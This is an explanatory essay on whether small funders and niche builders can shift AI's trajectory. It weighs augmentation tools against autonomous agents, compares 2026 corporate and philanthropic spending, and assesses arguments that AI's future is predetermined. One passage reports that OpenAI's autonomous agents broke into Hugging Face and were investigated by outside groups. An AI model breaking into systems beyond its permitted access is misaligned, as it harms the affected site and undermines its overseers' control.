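# Whether small funders and niche builders can shift the trajectory of AI development

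## What it would mean for a small actor to change the direction of AI

Most of the money in artificial intelligence comes from companies that expect a return. Much of it goes to frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. They spend it largely on bigger models and on autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. A far smaller group of people would like AI to develop differently. Some are small funders, meaning foundations, donors and pooled funds that do not mainly seek profit. Others are niche builders, meaning small companies, nonprofits and research groups that make AI tools or methods the large firms neglect. Together they have only a tiny fraction as much money as the commercial investors. People disagree about whether they can affect the trajectory of AI, meaning what kinds of AI people build,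 in what order, how fast and under what rules.

### One task, two designs

Many niche builders want to make augmentation tools, AI systems that help a person think, judge or work better while the person still decides. The difference from an agent is easiest to see on a single task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the example of a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022. It keeps the model, its software tools and the computer the same and varies only the user's role.

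In the design with the least autonomy, the user does the planning. She searches for reports and reads them, while the system suggests search terms and writes summaries when she asks. She then downloads data and writes code to chart it, and the system offers to complete her lines. In the design with the most autonomy, she only types her request. The system searches the literature, chooses research questions, downloads government datasets, writes and runs the analysis, and delivers a finished report with figures. She can read its activity log and shut it off in an emergency, but she can't redirect it. In three intermediate designs, the user shares the work, comments on it, or only approves certain steps.

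*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), calls for more AI that extends human judgment and opens new tasks to workers, and argues that the incentives of firms and developers may lead to too little investment in it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), adds a safety reason, which is that heavy use of agents erodes the skills and attention people need to oversee them.

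Whether a small actor can influence the autonomy of AI agents depends partly on how autonomy is defined. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as the most complex class of tasks that an agent can finish from end to end above a set success rate. On that definition, autonomy rises with capability, and whoever trains the best models largely controls it. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, so a very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy. A niche builder's opportunity is to choose how much an agent does alone, within the limits of what it could do alone.

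There is some evidence that the product built around a model affects how people use it. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people use its Claude models in different products. When people wrote a blog post or article in the chat and Cowork products, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which people use mainly for programming, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. Across all outputs, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for AI autonomy on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A difference of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on Sonnet, one of the Claude models. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of the difference must come from the users,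 since someone who wants to hand off a task will pick the product that makes it easy. Even so, the finding is encouraging for niche builders, who can seldom afford to train a frontier model but can build a product on top of one.

Augmentation is also common already. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers about 250,000 conversations and finds that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or nearly alone in 18.2% (58.7% for making presentation decks). But these figures cover only conversations, and Anthropic reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long agentic tasks, which chat transcripts do not fully capture. Feng and colleagues also observe that research on agents still concentrates on automation, probably in part because the usual tests measure what an agent completes by itself. So the case for more augmentation tools rests mainly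 on where development is heading.

### Getting the order right

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible. He thought people can still affect how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

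The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if they all arrive in the end. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that there was no strong reason vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, he argues, the New World could have escaped its massive pandemics.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) made the idea more precise. They propose looking for chances to change the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk across a whole set of technologies. They name three kinds of technology worth advancing. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect against a harm. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture at a fossil fuel plant, modify the risky technology itself. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy, do the same job with less risk. The approach works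 only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and also shift its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea and again lists philanthropic funders among those who might use it.

The word "specific" is important because people often disagree about what counts as protective. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) discusses several difficult cases. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with advanced AI, or it might give companies and governments power over them. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now include work on superintelligence. The list also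 included intelligence augmentation, but not every augmentation tool is protective. A tool that helps people reason or coordinate helps whoever has it, and Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. Anyone who funds such a tool on safety grounds should explain which risk it lowers and for whom.

### Applications, paradigms, rules and pace

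"Changing the direction of AI" can mean several things, some much harder than others. A small actor might make an application arrive sooner, help one underlying approach to AI win out over another, change the practices and rules that labs follow, or speed up or slow down the whole field.

An application is a particular use of AI, such as forecasting, fact-checking or automated negotiation. A builder can bring one forward by collecting the specialised data it needs, writing the software around the model, or designing a usable interface, so that the tool is ready as soon as the models are good enough. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks this could sometimes save only weeks or months for applications with obvious commercial value. It could save many months or even years for those that firms have little reason to build or find hard to imagine.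 Forethought finds a gain of decades hard to believe. These are judgments rather than measurements, but it makes sense that early funding would save less time on applications that promise more money.

A paradigm is an approach that many applications are built on. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) contrasts agents that developers assemble from a language model and surrounding software with agents that they train end to end. People can inspect the assembled kind more easily, so someone worried about safety might want it to become dominant. Changing the paradigm could have a longer-lasting effect than giving one application a head start, because later developers build on existing foundations (economists call this path dependence). It is also harder, because dominant paradigms often come from well-funded developers, and promoting a rival may cost more than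 a small funder has. Forethought suggests the more modest aim of getting a promising early approach enough investment for a serious trial.

The line between an application and a paradigm is blurry, since an application in one generation of technology sometimes becomes the foundation of the next. An augmentation tool for policy analysts is an application, while a training method that led models to seek a person's judgment by default would be closer to a paradigm. Such a method would reach many products whose makers had never heard of its inventor.

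A small group can affect the practices and rules of AI development without building any AI. These cover what labs test before a release, what they publish and what the law requires of them. Feng and colleagues, for instance, propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, which would test it and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. That body could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. Drafting such a scheme costs little compared with training a model, but its effect depends almost entirely on whether labs, customers or legislators adopt it.

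The overall pace is probably the hardest of the four to change deliberately, at least if the aim is to slow it. If a funder persuades one developer to hold back, another may do the work instead. Speeding something up doesn't require other developers to agree, which is partly why Forethought prefers acceleration. But a project that speeds up a protective use of AI may also speed up AI in general. Forethought expects negotiation tools to have a very small net effect on the overall pace, since they might attract investment to AI but also draw talented people away from core AI development. Tools that automate research are more worrying because progress in one area can spill over into others. A funder considering them has to weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against having less time to prepare for everything else.

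### What difference the money made

Whether a small funder or builder changes the direction of AI depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation pays a small team to build a program that helps journalists detect forged documents, and 1,000 journalists start using it when it comes out in month 12. Without the grant, a software company would have released an equally good program to the same journalists in month 18, so the grant's effect is to give them the program six months earlier.

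| Month | Total use with the grant (journalist-months) | Total use without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 24 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 36 | 24,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |

By month 36 the foundation can truthfully report 24,000 journalist-months of use, but three quarters of that would have happened without the grant. The grant gave journalists access six months earlier, and it adds nothing after month 18 because the market has caught up by then.

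A six-month head start may still matter a lot. Suppose that cheap software for producing convincing forgeries appears in month 15. The grant would give journalists a detector three months before the forgeries instead of three months after. If the forging software appeared in month 20, the detector would come first even without the grant. According to Forethought, a modest acceleration matters if it comes at a crucial time or compounds for a while. Some of the benefit would last beyond the six months if the early program gathered examples of forgeries that improved the month-18 detectors.

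The grant's value also depends on how other firms react. If the company sees a free detector and drops its own plans, charitable money has replaced commercial money, and the foundation may have to keep paying. If the company instead sees that journalists want a detector and releases its product early, the grant is worth more than the table shows.

The bigger problem is that once the grant-funded program exists, nobody can observe when the company would have released its detector without it, so month 18 is a guess. If the foundation thinks month 36 was equally likely, the expected head start is the average of 6 and 24 months, which is 15. The grant now looks two and a half times as good, even though its visible results are the same and only the assumption about the company has changed.

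### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to any small actor's attempt to change the direction of a technology, whether AI or an older one. What did the funder or builder spend? What changed? Would it have happened anyway? Did the technology keep developing in the direction they intended?

The cost of a change should include the money that others put in later. A small grant often comes before a much larger government programme or commercial investment, so counting only the first grant makes nearly any success look cheap. A claim of influence should also name the application, paradigm, rule or pace of development that changed. Press coverage and downloads may lead to such a change, but they don't count as one.

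The third question concerns the counterfactual effect, which depends largely on replaceability, or how far someone else would soon have done the same work. Useful evidence includes whether rivals were already working on it, how quickly a second version appeared, and why firms had not tried it earlier.

The fourth question is easy to forget once a project has plainly succeeded. A large firm might buy a popular augmentation tool and remove the steps where the user makes decisions. The tool would have spread widely, perhaps years earlier than it otherwise would have, but its founders would have helped build the kind of AI they wanted to offer an alternative to.

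Well-known cases also tend to be successes, because few people write about grants that failed, so a list of them overstates the odds of success. Suppose 100 projects start and 5 succeed, and historians later describe 4 of the successes and 4 of the 95 failures. Someone who reads all eight accounts would see a success rate of 50%, when the true rate was 5%.

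## How much money each side has in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft own much of the computing infrastructure that AI runs on. They plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and networking equipment. Philanthropists who fund AI safety expect to give about $1.85 billion that year, roughly $1 for every $400 the companies plan to spend. Both totals have flaws, and only a very small share of the philanthropic money is for augmentation tools.

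### What the companies spend

In October, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $220 billion over the year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The four companies spent over $210 billion of this in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the level of two years ago, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

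Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, also counts SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and puts spending by five companies at as much as $828 billion. The spending has begun to strain them. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on capital than their operations brought in. Investors could lose patience and force a slowdown, although the companies have already committed much of the money. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

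The frontier labs raise money separately. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $120 billion in the first quarter and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second. Companies that make generative AI applications raised $217.7 billion in the first half of the year, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Adding these sums to the capital spending would count some money twice, because the labs use part of what they raise to rent computing from the same large companies.

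### What philanthropists give to AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most detailed list of donors. Manifund is a platform for charitable grants and is also one of the funders listed. The 1 November version gives these figures, many of which are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
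| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
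| Total | about 566 | about 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside its original donor, Jaan Tallinn. So the field depends on fewer people than a list of 13 funders suggests.

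The four companies' capital spending for 2026, $720–740 billion, is 389 to 400 times the $1.85 billion philanthropic budget for AI safety. In the third quarter they spent $210 billion, about $2.28 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the year's philanthropic budget in about 19 and a half hours.

### How far to trust the comparison

Some of the philanthropic money appears twice in the table. Coefficient funds BlueDot, for example, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund doesn't think this double counting changes the overall picture much. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is less certain. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of them.

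Sources also differ on what Coefficient's $1 billion covers. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks generally, which would include engineered pandemics. But in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September, Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and building up the field, and counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. These are also commitments rather than payments. Coefficient's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The grantees will spend much of this after 2026.

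Manifund leaves out some donors. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, launched a coalition called Humanity AI. They promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, artists, jobs and personal security, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). Adding this $100 million a year would reduce the companies' lead to about 370 to 380 times.

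The commercial figure has the opposite problem, because it includes spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and even that division serves many customers who aren't using AI. Not all AI spending is for autonomous agents either, since the same chips can run an agent or a tool that suggests edits to a person's draft. But capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries, a large cost for any AI developer.

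Even if only half of the capital spending were for AI and the true philanthropic total were $1.5 billion, the companies would still be spending more than 240 times as much.

### The part meant for augmentation tools

Most AI safety money goes to areas such as research on controlling models, security, policy and training new researchers. Manifund's table has no column for augmentation tools, and nobody seems to publish a total for their funding. One of the few funding sources with a related purpose is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's themed round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The fund set aside an estimated $2–4 million for it, an amount the four large companies spend on capital every one to three minutes, and hadn't published the results by 1 November.

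Even this may overstate the amount, because self-enhancement can include projects unrelated to AI tools. But the fund's estimates can also be far too low. It expected to give $2–4 million in its "Freedom" track this year and recommended $31.2 million.

Larger sums come from outside the AI safety field. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers, social workers and similar professions, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. That averages about $67 million a year, perhaps 20 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. If the tools leave decisions to those professionals, they fully qualify as augmentation tools. But they are meant to improve particular public services, and may do so without affecting what AI companies build for anyone else.

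Probably only tens of millions of the $1.85 billion are open to niche builders, and much of that is limited to a specific profession or problem.

### The money expected from AI wealth

Philanthropists may soon have far more to give. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns a large stake in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company generously matches employees' donations. Both companies have filed confidentially to go public, and a listing would make it much easier for these donors to sell their shares.

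Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May how much this could add up to.

| Source | Calculation | Charitable assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | an older estimate of $20–40 billion, raised because the company's value has grown | about $60 billion |
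| Total | | about $370 billion |

She then assumed the donors would want to give away 10% of this each year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors gave 15%, they would give roughly $100 billion a year. For comparison, Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

Critics mostly object to the 10% giving rate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate held in July, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly puts the rate for the very rich at about 1.2%. At that rate, giving from $370 billion would be $4.4 billion a year instead of $37 billion. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) agrees with Allardice and cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think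 of only two major billionaires who have consistently given away at least 10% of their fortunes a year.

These rates aren't quite comparable with Ransohoff's. The critics divide gifts by a person's whole fortune, while her $370 billion includes only money that a foundation holds or that she expects donors to set aside for charity. Foundations typically pay out 5–9% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time) average 20–25%. Reich replies that some donor-advised funds sit untouched for decades despite that average. He also thinks Ransohoff's estimate could turn out too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to spend quickly.

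So far the largest donor has given very little relative to its wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of its assets. Its giving has since sped up, with $1 billion in grants approved over the past eight months and several hundred million paid out, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on its tax filing. The approved sum is still only about 0.6% of the stake, and it also pays for medical research and other causes unrelated to AI safety.

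Other AI wealth will also go to causes besides AI safety. Fortune describes informal dinners about factory farming at AI companies, including OpenAI. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how much would reach AI safety, strictly defined. In its main scenario, new funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays flat, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well in the first year. That limit looks too low, since Manifund's funders already expect to give twice as much in 2026, although Manifund defines the field more broadly. Even $6.84 billion would be less than 1% of the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend in 2027.

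The model does capture a real constraint, the need for someone to choose the grants. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. A new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May. A small augmentation project could easily be passed over, because a $200,000 grant may take nearly as long to investigate as a $20 million one.

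### Funders who own what they may need to restrain

Much of the new money would come from shares in companies that its recipients may need to criticise. In July, autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI asked two outside groups, including Redwood Research, to investigate. Coefficient's CEO, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. If shares in OpenAI and Anthropic fund the next such organisation, its budget will depend on how well those companies do.

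TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for outside scrutiny just when it was most needed. Scrutiny would be more urgent if prices fell after a serious accident, but there would be less to scrutinise if they fell because AI had stopped improving.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. A donor who holds billions in Anthropic shares would lose money if a nonprofit persuaded legislators to slow down frontier labs. Some donors would probably support the nonprofit anyway, but grantees could learn to avoid certain proposals without anyone telling them to. The conflict is greater at the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company as well as profiting from it. Selling the shares would remove much of the financial conflict, but not a donor's friendships or loyalty to former colleagues.

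In October, Coefficient Giving announced that when it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will by default donate its shares directly to the Against Malaria Foundation and keep no financial interest in the company. Manifund reports that the aim is to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy independent of companies that the policies would affect. According to the charity, Coefficient thinks it will put several hundred million dollars into such companies by the end of 2027.

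This policy covers shares from Coefficient's own investments, but not people who own AI shares and give money through Coefficient. Smith describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Coefficient's existing wealth is also linked to the industry, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, is one of the four big spenders. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, is stricter and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It still hopes to raise about $100 million this year, so a funder can refuse this money and remain one of the larger ones in the field. The whole field would find it much harder to refuse the money and still grow as fast as Ransohoff expects.

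### The price of an idea

At a ratio of 400 to 1, no small funder can build a rival to Amazon's data centres or keep buying up chips to slow the field down. But a niche builder whose product runs on a frontier lab's model also benefits from capital spending. The builder's tool may get better as commercial spending rises, even though the ratio gets worse.

The ratio would also matter less if progress in AI came mainly from ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have done more than anything else to improve model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models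 have usually been too high.

A training run of 10^26 operations might cost roughly $140 million. This assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). So the largest small funders could afford a training run of this size, but they would need the staff and methods to make good use of it.

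But the final training run is only part of the cost of a model. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and they often need large experiments to learn whether a method that works on a small model also works on a big one. That helps explain why Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Small funders are at less of a disadvantage where tests are cheap, as they can be for an interface, a dataset or a draft rule.

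Researchers also cost less than data centres. At $500,000 a year each for salary, computing and overheads, $1.85 billion would support 3,700 researchers, though funders would struggle to find that many suitable people. Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

However, Kaplan's evidence is about how capable models become, and a small actor may want to change the direction of AI instead. An algorithm that makes training cheaper benefits every developer, so labs have a strong reason to adopt it, and they can use the savings to build more powerful agents. A philanthropist who funded it might speed up the development they hoped to counterbalance. Methods that keep a person involved in decisions, or rules such as the inspections between labs that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize to start, may cost no more to invent. But they can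 slow a product or delay its release, so a lab needs some other reason to accept them, such as customer demand, staff pressure or a law.

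## The claim that the future of AI is already fixed, and the replies to it

Cheap ideas don't help a small funder if market forces decide what people build anyway. The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that makes simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents, think they do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, consider the choice between agents that do entire jobs and tools that merely help people with their work, and call it a false choice. Their argument has four steps:

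1. People discover a technology soon after its prerequisites exist.
2. Societies cannot permanently refuse a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage.
3. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, so it gives that kind of advantage.
4. Therefore someone will build agents that do whole jobs, whatever anyone else decides.

Proponents of the claim that AI's future is already fixed compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. If this is right, a philanthropist who pays for augmentation tools can at most delay the arrival of AI agents.

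### Inventions that arrive when their time comes

The evidence for the first step is that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines in March and April 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

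Isolated societies also arrive at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities with rectangular street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax-collecting bureaucracies and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

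A list of simultaneous discoveries is good evidence that few inventions depend on a single inventor. If Bell had given up in 1875, people would still have had telephones, probably not much later. The list is weaker evidence that inventions come as soon as they are possible, since it leaves out everything that people could have invented centuries earlier but didn't.

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives examples of what the list leaves out. The title is his name for the belief that technology's course is predestined, which he thinks excuses people from responsibility for what they build. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Incas used llamas to carry goods but not to pull carts. In the second century BC, the Greeks built a mechanical calculator for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

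A determinist could answer that the Aztecs lacked a prerequisite, since they had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows. The larger problem is that a determinist can nearly always find a missing prerequisite after the fact, or ask for more time. Wheels are common in Mexico City today, but only because Europeans brought them. If neither a missing invention nor a delay of centuries counts against the theory, it is unfalsifiable, as Drago complains.

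The founders' main example from AI is GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022. Two years is very quick compared with the Aztec wheel, but this is one case, and it doesn't explain why so many chips existed by 2020. Two years is also a long time for a small funder who wants a protective tool to arrive before a danger does.

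Even when people want the same product, they may not settle on the same design. Household refrigerators could have burned natural gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric motors to the power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. The example suggests that the design was not fixed in advance, but because the power industry was a large actor, it doesn't suggest that a foundation could have chosen the design.

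### Technologies that people refuse

Barnett and colleagues argue that the real test of whether a society can turn down a technology is one that does something nothing else can. Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job about as well for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than conventional ones, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

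They give several more examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Human cloning is harder for them to explain. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a large advantage, and that people have resisted it for only about one generation.

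Drago objects that the claim was originally about technologies in general but now covers only those with a decisive advantage. Narrowing it is legitimate and makes it more believable, but the founders need a way to tell in advance which technologies are decisive. If they decide that a technology is not decisive because a society refused it, no refusal could prove them wrong.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, criticised the essay on the forum LessWrong, and commenters on his post raised possible counterexamples. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for between 300 and 700 years, although foreigners had enormous incentives to get it. The world has fewer nuclear weapons than it did at the peak of the Cold War, and countries have refrained from using the ones they have. One commenter argued that cloning would give a country an immense advantage, because it could raise copies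 of its greatest mathematicians. The same commenter pointed out that a delay of one generation, which the founders consider too short to tell us much, could be very useful if the technology were superintelligence.

These cases make long delays look realistic, and the founders accept that delay and regulation may be possible. None of the cases proves that a society can refuse a decisive technology forever, and China did lose its monopoly on silk.

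Kulveit's own objection is about collective agency, the ability of large groups to act on purpose. He agrees that humanity isn't very good at this now, but he thinks it is getting better, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. He describes people who build coordination technology and AI that empowers humans as racing against people who are trying to make human labour worthless. One commenter gave the first group almost no chance of winning. Kulveit offers little evidence that collective agency is improving, and the improvement would have to come soon. Still, he is right that the founders take today's level of coordination for granted.

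Scholars have long debated this claim under the name technological determinism. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner also treated simultaneous invention as a sign that technologies follow a set sequence. But he thought determinism fitted a particular period, when capitalism had unleashed technical change and the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in which groups with strong economic or military rivals have to adopt whatever makes them more powerful or lose out to those that do, while groups without such rivals have more choice. A commenter on Kulveit's post gives a fitting example in Japan, which did fairly well for a long time in isolation after its civil wars ended, without racing to keep up with anyone.

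On this view, the founders' argument should be most convincing for frontier agents, since companies and countries are competing hard over them. It should be much less convincing for a tool that helps parole officers read case files, because designing that tool differently would put few companies out of business and would not make any country lose a war.

### Would anyone still want a tool?

The founders' explanation of nuclear power depends heavily on their third step. By their own account, a society can pass over a technology if a substitute works about as well and costs little more. For AI, the question is then whether a person with a good AI tool is a close enough substitute for an agent.

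Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist people in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but they expect full automation to reach virtually every job eventually. They use the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a human cleaner, but the cleaner still has to be there. A fully autonomous robot doesn't need the cleaner, so a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

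Drago thinks the outcome is more open. First, he argues that money alone can't produce better AI, because very few people can advance the frontier. Meta reportedly had to raise an offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If enough of these people chose to work on augmentation, it would improve faster. This is true, but a foundation that can't match such offers would have to attract people who care enough about the work to accept far less. The shortage of researchers might also end if AI takes over more of the research.

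Drago's second point is that people who are afraid of losing their jobs will pay for tools that keep them competitive. He expects this "countermarket" to be extremely large. There are more individual workers than companies looking to automate, so the makers of these tools would get more feedback and could improve them faster. Costs might fall with scale, as they did for solar panels. He adds that this has to happen while ordinary people still have money to spend.

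The worker wants the tool, but her employer decides whether to keep her. Suppose an analyst costs $60 an hour, and a new tool lets her write three reports an hour instead of one. Each report now costs $20. If an AI agent can write a report for $5, she is still four times as expensive, and her employer needs some other reason to keep her. Perhaps she makes fewer serious mistakes, or the law requires a person to sign the report, or clients want someone they can question.

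One of Drago's answers is to train a model on one person's knowledge and give that person control of it, as his company, Workshop Labs, was working to do. Such a model could beat a general one at tasks that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. That seems plausible for some jobs, at least until the employer persuades the worker to give the same knowledge to an agent. Part of Drago's case is weaker now, because it relied on how clumsy agents were in 2025, and people now give them much longer tasks. He doesn't guarantee that his approach will work, and says that Mechanize can't guarantee its own either.

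Even if the founders are right about most jobs, augmentation tools could still be useful. The fourth step is that agents will exist, but people can still use other tools for decisions they want to make themselves. In his replies to Kulveit, Barnett himself expects some service jobs to survive because customers prefer a human, with childcare as a possible example. A funder who wants jurors to have a good tool for checking evidence doesn't need to stop agents from doing most other work.

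### Destination, order and timing

Barnett and colleagues expect roughly the same technologies, sequence and route whatever people choose. The claim about where technology ends up is worth separating from the claims about the order and timing of the steps.

The claim that AI's destination is fixed has the most support. If AI that does nearly every job is possible and extremely profitable, and nobody enforces a lasting agreement against it, someone will probably build it eventually.

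The claim that technologies must arrive in a fixed order is weaker. Some sequences are fixed, and Barnett and colleagues rightly note that nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. But many technologies don't depend on each other. As Drago puts it, people don't need bigger arrows before they can build bigger shields. Simultaneous invention is very weak evidence about the order of two technologies when neither is a prerequisite for the other.

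The founders themselves concede that the timing can change. They write that the only real choice is whether to "hasten" the revolution or wait for others to start it. They also argue that speeding up automation is desirable, partly because new cures could greatly extend the lives of people alive today, and they end by inviting software engineers to help accelerate it. Those cures could arrive earlier only if the date of automation can move, so the choice can't just be about who does the work.

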